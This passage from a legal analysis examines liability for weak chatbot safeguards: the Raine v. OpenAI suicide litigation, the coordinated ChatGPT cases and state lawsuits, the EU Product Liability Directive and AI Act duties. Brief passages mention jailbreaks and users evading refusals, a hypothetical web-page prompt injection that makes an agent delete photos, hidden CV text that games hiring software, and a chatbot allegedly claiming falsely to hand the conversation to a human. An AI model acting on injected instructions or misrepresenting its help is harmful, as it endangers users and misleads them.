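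The family also criticizes how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The lower score doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. But Adam exchanged as many as 650 messages a day with ChatGPT, so the single-question score was weak evidence of how the model would behave with him. The Raines allege that Altman cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that OpenAI could launch GPT-4o before a Google event.

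On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family's October 2025 *First Amended Complaint* quotes this as an admission. The post is strong evidence that the weakness was real and that long, ordinary conversations could expose it. But the failure-to-warn claim may depend on when OpenAI learned of the weakness, and the post is weaker evidence of what the company knew before April, because OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time".

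### Does an existing safeguard prove that a better design was feasible?

Developers often say that nobody fully understands why a language model produces a particular sentence. The National Law Review article on the consolidated cases quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying much the same and suggests that the usual search for a feasible alternative design may not suit these systems. This is a problem for a plaintiff who wants the model itself retrained to behave perfectly. It matters much less for an external safeguard, because a developer can filter a model's output or end a conversation without understanding the model's weights.

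The Raines try to avoid the problem by pointing to OpenAI's existing safeguards. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, such as an entire recent book about OpenAI. They argue that the company could have done the same for conversations about suicide, but chose to protect publishers and not their son.

The family's amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm. OpenAI allegedly did so in May 2024, when it issued the Model Spec, a document that sets out how ChatGPT should behave. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the further allegation that a revision two months before Adam's death removed these subjects from the list of content ChatGPT must not produce. The family says that copyright stayed on the list. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT's Self-Harm Guardrails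 in Lead-Up to Teen's Death* dates the two changes to May 8, 2024, and February 12, 2025.

If OpenAI once had a stricter safeguard, it can hardly claim that one was technically impossible or too expensive to build. Courts often refuse to let a plaintiff prove fault by showing that a company fixed its product after an accident, because they don't want to discourage repairs. That rule doesn't cover a safeguard that existed before the death.

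The old design was not necessarily better. The risk-utility test compares all the effects of a design, and OpenAI could argue that a chatbot which stops replying at the first mention of suicide abandons people who might have accepted help. Copyright is also an easier problem, because a filter can compare an answer with known text, while a safeguard against self-harm has to distinguish a novelist or a worried friend from someone in danger. Even the copyright safeguards can fail, as the *Harry Potter* experiment showed.

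The Raines will also have to connect the Model Spec with what ChatGPT did, because the document describes intended behavior and a model may not follow it. Their amended complaint alleges both that OpenAI removed the rule requiring refusal and that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Both allegations can be true if the model was allowed to discuss suicide but not to give instructions. In that case, the instructions Adam received broke the rules then in force, and the family would need to show that the earlier rule would have worked better. An expert might test this by giving Adam's messages to the model under both sets of rules. The family's argument is strong on feasibility and cost, but it still needs evidence that the old safeguard would have saved Adam.

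The family's lawyers say the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025).

A safeguard that only appears to exist can also cause harm, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. In a separate case, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing the conversation over to a human, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

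### Misuse and causation

OpenAI answered the Raines' allegations in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Two of its main points were that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also blamed Adam for not heeding warnings and for trying to get around the safeguards, and blamed others for not responding to his obvious distress.

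The 100 referrals help both sides. They show that a safeguard was working, and a jury might doubt that one more message would have changed anything. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued. By the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, which is about a dozen times for every referral if both counts are right.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves. In California, a defect must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause. Self-harm safeguards are also meant for vulnerable users. But the family still has to show that a better safeguard would have made a difference, which is harder to prove because his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT.

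OpenAI also relies on its terms. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's statement that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

Misuse is a weak defense here. In California, it defeats a product liability claim only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI plainly foresaw this use, since it had written a rule against it and built a detector for it. The attempts to evade the safeguards might help OpenAI's defense more, depending on how much effort they took. A teenager who says his request is for a story is far easier to foresee than a researcher who runs five thousand garbled prompts.

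A user's own fault can also reduce the damages without ending the case. If a jury put the loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to the user, the developer would owe $7 million. Jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* and eleven other cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. Coordination puts similar lawsuits from different California courts before one judge, who can then decide common issues once. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a judge was assigned to run them.

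At a hearing on July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift expects the litigation to last for years. As of early December 2026, there was no known trial date or ruling on whether the complaints state valid claims. The newer complaints also concern other safeguards. In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

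Some cases involve victims who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated state proceeding, and his estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused in April, partly because the state case is about the killing and the federal one is about the suicide, and that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. Seeborg didn't rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

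The two estates face different defenses. OpenAI can say that Soelberg ignored warnings or broke its terms, but his mother never agreed to any terms. Against her estate, OpenAI can argue that it had no reason to expect violence against her. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company made a similar argument when it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Records of what OpenAI's systems flagged could matter more here than in the suicide cases, since a developer that detects a specific threat is in a worse position than one whose filter misses it.

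### Nine state lawsuits

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share the same lawyers and large identical passages.

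These eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. They say that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, that it tested new models too little before release, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate efforts to identify which users were children. The harms they cite include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, and dangerous medical advice. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

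A deception claim depends on whether a safeguard matches what the company told the public about it. The plaintiff usually doesn't have to prove that a better design was affordable or that the weakness caused a particular death. A filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous replies might therefore be reasonable under Hand's formula, but an advertisement describing the chatbot as safe for children could still be misleading. The states' claims may also be easier to prove than the families' claims, because advertisements and public statements are easier to obtain than evidence of what would have saved one person's life.

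## What does the EU's new Product Liability Directive ask of safeguards?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect, however careful they were. Member states must write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026, so no court has applied them yet.

Safeguards still matter under this strict liability, because the injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective. With a chatbot, that will often mean proving that its safeguards let through something they should have stopped.

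### Which products and companies the directive covers

The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays. Its recitals, which explain the articles but aren't rules, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction under the old directive in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

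Chatbot developers will probably argue that a dangerous answer is also only information. Users have the better argument, because the software generates the answer as it runs, and the recitals refer to software causing damage "through its execution". But the text doesn't settle the issue, and a ruling for developers would remove many chatbot cases from the directive.

A company that builds an app on another developer's model is liable for the whole product. The model's supplier is also liable if a defect in the model made the app defective, unless the supplier proves that the app's design or the app company's instructions were at fault. Goldman's worry about model suppliers after *Garcia* has partly come true in the EU. Noncommercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

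The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original date of December 9, which would have left products released that day under neither directive. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them, which a software update can do. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might count as a substantial modification if it created a danger that the original risk assessment hadn't foreseen, but a small fix to a filter probably wouldn't.

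### When a weak safeguard is a defect

Suppose Mia, a 16-year-old in Berlin, uses a chatbot that its developer released in February 2027 and advertises for homework. The chatbot refuses to help with extreme diets in short conversations but refuses less reliably in long ones. After talking to it every evening for weeks, Mia follows a starvation diet it planned for her and ends up in hospital with heart damage.

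A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what Mia's parents expected. It has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those in the directive bear on safeguards:

- **Foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, and the recitals give the behavior of children as an example.
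- **The intended users.** A developer that advertises to schoolchildren has to consider what schoolchildren need.
- **Presentation.** Warnings count, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line telling users to check health advice with a doctor wouldn't be enough.
- **Learning.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.
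- **Cybersecurity and other legal safety requirements.** A vulnerability can itself be a defect.
- **Protective purpose.** If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts. This could matter for a content filter or parental-control app that a company sells separately.

Mia has a good case on these factors, since long conversations are a normal use of a chatbot and the developer wanted teenagers as customers. She doesn't have to prove that a better design was available at acceptable cost, as plaintiffs in many US states do, though a court could still consider feasibility when deciding what the public may expect. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, and it would be hard to argue that people are entitled to a chatbot that never makes a mistake.

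The developer can also improve its safeguard without conceding the case, because a better version doesn't by itself prove the earlier one was defective. Mia would need other evidence, such as test results from before she was hurt.

### Getting hold of the test results

Mia's family has her conversations but not the developer's test results. Under Article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Her chat history and medical records might be enough to make the claim plausible.

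According to the directive's recitals, disclosure can include documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying its evidence, such as a table of failure rates by length of conversation. A court can also order a company to present technical material in an easily understood form. In its survey of the national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith expects a significant change in countries where parties traditionally had little access to each other's documents. It warns companies that in many member states disclosure could include messages from their in-house lawyers, which aren't privileged there.

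Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they must consider trade secrets. So Mia couldn't demand every internal message in the hope of finding something useful. The developer can also ask for her evidence, perhaps including what she read elsewhere about dieting.

### What a court may presume

Mia has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in five situations:

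| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was required to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction causes harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
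| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A fluent, friendly diet plan fits that category less easily, so Mia would do better to rely on excessive difficulty. She would have to show that a defect was likely, a lower standard than the high degree of probability that many national courts normally require. She wouldn't have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

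The presumption about typical harm may help claimants less at first, because courts are supposed to base it mainly on similar cases and few cases about chatbots have been decided. Once a court has found a particular model defective, later claimants should find it easier to prove their case. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and users of the same model version could argue that their product belongs to such a series.

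### From a breached safety rule to a presumed defect

The presumption based on safety requirements connects liability to regulation, including possibly the AI Act. Mia would have to go through these steps:

1. She identifies a mandatory product safety requirement that applied to the chatbot. The developer's own policy or a voluntary standard isn't enough.
2. She shows that the requirement is meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
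3. She proves that the chatbot didn't comply, perhaps using the test records the developer disclosed.
4. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
5. She proves that the defect caused her injury, or shows that the injury is typical of such a defect, in which case the court presumes the link.
6. The developer tries to rebut either presumption. It might show that the breach didn't make the chatbot less safe, or that Mia had already started the diet when she first asked about it.

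For now, Mia would probably not get past the first step if she relied on the AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for one large group of high-risk systems won't apply until December 2, 2027, and a general homework chatbot may not be high-risk anyway. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2, 2026. But Mia knew she was talking to software, so a breach of that duty would have little to do with her injury.

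The AI Act should be more useful to someone harmed by a high-risk system. Suppose a company first sells software for ranking emergency calls in 2028 and skips the accuracy testing that the Act requires. A patient whose ambulance came too late could argue that the testing rule exists to prevent this kind of harm. The recital on this presumption gives general product safety law and rules requiring a product to log its operation as examples, and doesn't mention the AI Act. But Article 10 covers mandatory product safety requirements in any EU or national law, which seems broad enough to include many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

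### Why reasonable care isn't a defense

Under the development risk defense, a developer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense can produce the opposite result from a claim to have taken reasonable care, though the two sound similar.

The defense depends on the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. It fails if the developer missed a weakness that an accessible research paper had explained, even after months of adversarial testing. If nobody could have found the weakness, the defense can succeed even for a developer that did no testing. Under a negligence rule, the developer that tested carefully would have the better chance.

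The defense also depends on whether a defect could have been discovered, not whether it could have been fixed. AISI keeps finding universal jailbreaks, so a developer would struggle to argue that they are undiscoverable, even if nobody knows how to remove them all. In Mia's case, OpenAI had publicly described the problem with long conversations in August 2025, well before her chatbot came out. The chatbot's developer would have to show that its product's weakness was different and that no available test could have revealed it.

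The date used to judge what was known could decide some cases. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period when the manufacturer controlled it. Developers will prefer the earlier date. The recital that explains the defense mentions only the period of control, which supports users' argument that a developer must keep up with research for as long as it can update the product.

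Member states can also restrict the defense. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Mia's developer could therefore use the defense in Germany but not in Finland.

### Control through updates

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, such as when an owner damages a kettle. This defence rarely helps a chatbot developer, because it doesn't apply to defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

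If an update in April 2027 had weakened the refusals, Mia's developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the February version was safe. It could also be liable for failing to provide an update needed to keep the chatbot safe. According to the recitals, the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a company that stops providing them may have to pay for the harm that follows.

An owner who fails to install a security update can lose some or all of their compensation. That rule suits software installed on a phone or in a car, but users of a hosted chatbot get whatever version the developer runs, so they usually have no updates to install.

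### Users, attackers and terms of use

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If Mia had spent days looking for ways around the refusals, the developer could cite that as fault, although her age and illness would count in her favor. Under the directive, terms that exclude the developer's liability have no effect against an injured person. Terms forbidding health questions might still be evidence about whether her use was foreseeable or whether she was at fault.

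A third party's act doesn't reduce a developer's liability for a defective product. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI agent to delete its user's family photos. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, its developer owes the user full compensation, despite the attacker's role.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, so Mia could claim for her heart damage and for diagnosed depression. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. Deleted or corrupted data are covered if the owner doesn't use them for work. If a freelancer's only laptop, used both for work and privately, is destroyed, the freelancer can therefore claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

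Claimants can recover financial losses, such as medical bills or lost wages, that result from covered damage. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without an injury or damage to property or data, isn't enough by itself for a claim under the directive, and neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

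Copyright claims fall outside the directive for the same reason. An author whose novel leaks from a chatbot may lose sales or license fees, but the leak hasn't damaged her property or deleted her files in the sense the directive requires, so she has to use copyright law.

### Which countries have implemented it

Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria held a consultation on its draft until November 12 but still had no government bill in parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

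A directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. If Mia lived in Vienna and Austria had still not put the directive into national law, she would have to sue under the old national law. Austrian courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they couldn't rewrite it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people with losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory system. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it saw no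 prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

Such claimants now depend mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove fault and lets a developer defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. Some politicians want to reopen the issue. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 26 that lawmakers were split over bringing AI liability rules back.

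## Which EU AI Act duties turn on whether a safeguard works?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, relies on regulators rather than compensation claims for enforcement. Fines don't go to victims, though a breach can help an injured person sue under the Product Liability Directive. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use these systems, have fewer.

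Some of the duties demand a result, some a reasonable effort, and some only a process that the provider documents. A provider can follow a required process and still have a leaky safeguard. It can also have an excellent safeguard and break the law by keeping no record of its tests. Most of the articles mix these demands:

| Duty | Key words | What it demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management for high-risk systems (Article 9) | remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | A documented process and a defensible judgment | December 2027 or August 2028 |
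| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | "an appropriate level" | A result that varies with the system's purpose | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content (Article 50) | "as far as this is technically feasible" | A mark on the output, and reasonable effort to make it last | August 2026 |
| Copyright policy for general-purpose models (Article 53) | "a policy to comply" | A process | August 2025 |
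| Testing and reducing systemic risk (Article 55) | "assess and mitigate" | Documented tests, prompt reports and an effort to reduce risk | August 2025 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems (Article 5) | "reliably prevent" | Close to a result, limited by what is reasonable | December 2026 |

### High-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, as *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Some applicants hide white text in their CVs that instructs the software to rank them first, so the company adds a safeguard that removes hidden text.

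Article 9 requires the company to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and choose measures against them. The duty covers only risks that better design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges this or what level is acceptable. Most providers of hiring software and similar systems assess their own compliance, so in practice the company judges first and an authority can disagree later.

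The Commission's 2021 proposal would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Lawmakers changed this to as far as "technically feasible". That change alone seems small, since a technically feasible measure can still be ruinously expensive. But the duty covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce, which leaves room to argue about cost.

Article 9 also requires the company to test the software before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but it doesn't specify a maximum failure rate. The company might decide that no more than 1 in 1,000 tampered CVs may reach the shortlist. If 4 in 1,000 get through, the software has failed the company's own standard, and the company would struggle to defend selling it. A threshold of 1 in 10 would have let it pass, but an authority could object that this is far too lax for hiring.

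Article 15 regulates performance more directly. A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. It must also withstand outsiders who try to change its results by exploiting its weaknesses, as the applicants with white text do. "Appropriate" is vague, but the provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which an authority can check. A company that declares 95 percent accuracy and delivers 80 percent can't easily argue that 80 percent was appropriate.

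Under Article 82, a national authority can order a provider to fix a system that complies with these articles if the authority finds that the system is still dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The order isn't a fine, but it means that a provider can't rely on compliance documents alone to show that a safeguard is good enough.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

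The delay lasts longer for older systems. A company that starts selling its ranking software before December 2027 won't have to comply until it significantly changes the design, unless the software is for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. A small fix to the filter for hidden text probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but a full redesign might, so a provider with an old, weak system could have a reason not to redesign it.

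### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. There are exceptions, such as one for tools that only help with standard editing. The marking method must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Cost, the type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art all count in deciding what is feasible.

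A label in an image file's metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark in the pixels can survive. A provider that relied on metadata alone would struggle to argue that nothing better was feasible. Text is harder to mark, because a short answer has little room for a hidden pattern and a user can rewrite it. If nobody can build a text watermark that survives rewriting, a provider doesn't breach Article 50 by lacking one.

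The marking duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. The law firm COBALT notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that providers can follow a voluntary code on marking.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate rules since August 2, 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Omnibus did not postpone either date.

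Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright". The policy must cover finding and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. The article doesn't mention outputs, so a model that reproduced a whole novel could infringe copyright in countries such as Germany without its provider breaching Article 53, as long as the provider had a proper policy.

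Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
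- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- give the model and its hardware an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A provider can meet one of these duties and still breach another. One that finds a jailbreak for making biological weapons, documents it carefully and then does nothing has tested the model but has probably failed to reduce the risk. One that never runs adversarial tests breaches Article 55 however well its model refuses harmful requests. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable. It doesn't say how far a provider must reduce a risk, so the Commission and the developers use a code to fill the gap.

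### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the code, five of them about copyright (EPRS, 2025). Developers can choose whether to sign it.

One of the Code's copyright measures goes beyond the wording of Article 53. Signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. The Code specifies no failure rate. OpenAI could cite GPT-4.1's resistance in the *Harry Potter* experiment to argue that its safeguards are proportionate. Google would probably have a harder time defending Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reproduced the book's text without a jailbreak.

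The safety chapter sets out a more elaborate way to decide whether safeguards are good enough. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and says in advance how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It then evaluates the model, allows a safety margin and explains its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must take further measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model.

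Safeguards also have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and retraining. AISI has a record of finding universal jailbreaks, so the standard can't require safeguards to be unbreakable. A company might argue that the risk is acceptable if experts need weeks to find a jailbreak. That argument is reasonable when attackers have little time or skill, but it is weaker once somebody publishes the jailbreak.

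The Code sets deadlines for the duty to report incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

Twenty-one organizations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page. Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. xAI chose to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, so it did not promise to prevent infringing outputs. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's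 *General FAQ*. They could fairly argue that Article 53 requires a copyright policy but not an output filter.

### What the Code protects against

Signing the Code mainly makes it easier to deal with the AI Office. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and Bertuzzi reported that they expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

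But the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as the European Union confirmed in the recitals to the Omnibus. When a technical standard creates one, a company that follows the standard counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise. Under the Code, the Commission can accept that a signatory followed every step and still conclude that it didn't do enough about a particular risk.

Signing the Code does not shield a company from other laws either. Under the copyright chapter, courts still decide whether a company has infringed. OpenAI had already signed when the Munich court ruled against it over song lyrics in November 2025. That case concerned earlier conduct, but signing would have been no defense to later copying. An injured user can also bring a product liability claim against a signatory, although evidence that the company ignored its commitments might help the user more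 than evidence of compliance would help the company.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced the start date in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers ordinary image generators as well as nudification apps, and whether an ordinary generator is legal depends on how good its safeguards are.

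One of the two ways a provider can break the ban is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates in photos is illegal even if its filters block some requests. The provider of a system that makes intimate images of adults needs a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent.

The other way concerns systems with a different purpose, such as a general photo editor. Its provider breaks the ban if both of these are true:

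1. The system's design or capabilities make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The recitals list refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A provider that copies the industry's usual filters but never tests them would have trouble showing that they meet this standard. Even the best available filters could fall short of it if they let too much through. Article 50's duty to mark content robustly is less strict, because it applies only as far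 as is technically feasible.

The better reading of the Act is that a rare failure doesn't make a system illegal. "Reliably prevent" in the article sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce" in the recital, but EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, and the requirement that safeguards be "reasonable" also suggests they don't have to be perfect. Suppose a photo editor's filter stops 9,990 of 10,000 test requests. If the ten failures all use one misspelled word that works every time, anyone can repeat it and the provider has to fix it. If the failures are random, the provider can argue that the outcome isn't reproducible. That argument would be weak if users could keep retrying, since at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 they would need an average of 1,000 clicks to get an image the filter should have blocked.

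The ban also requires providers to keep working on safeguards after release. If a photo editor was safe at launch, its provider can still break the law a year later by ignoring reports of a new way around the safeguards. For a hosted service, the recitals suggest tracking how people get around the safeguards.

Models that anyone can download are harder to judge, because users can run them without the developer's filter or retrain them. Retraining would probably count as a "significant technical modification", which helps the provider. But a user may only have to download a small add-on that someone else has trained, which takes minutes. The Act doesn't specify whether using an add-on counts as a significant modification. The recitals say that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system, including open-source release, so regulators can't expect the provider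 to recall every copy.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, however good or bad the system's safeguards are. An advertising agency that uses a photo editor with poor filters for lawful work isn't in breach if the editor accidentally produces a forbidden image. Private individuals acting for personal reasons aren't deployers under the Act, although they may be committing a crime under national law. The Act therefore puts most of the responsibility for stopping private misuse on providers.

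*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on December 3, one day into the ban, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. That is too soon to judge the ban. These sites exist to produce the forbidden images, so the difficulty is finding and stopping their operators, and nobody has to decide whether their filters are adequate.

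### Who enforces the Act, and the maximum fines

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would handle a nudification complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally handle one about a small app built on another company's model.

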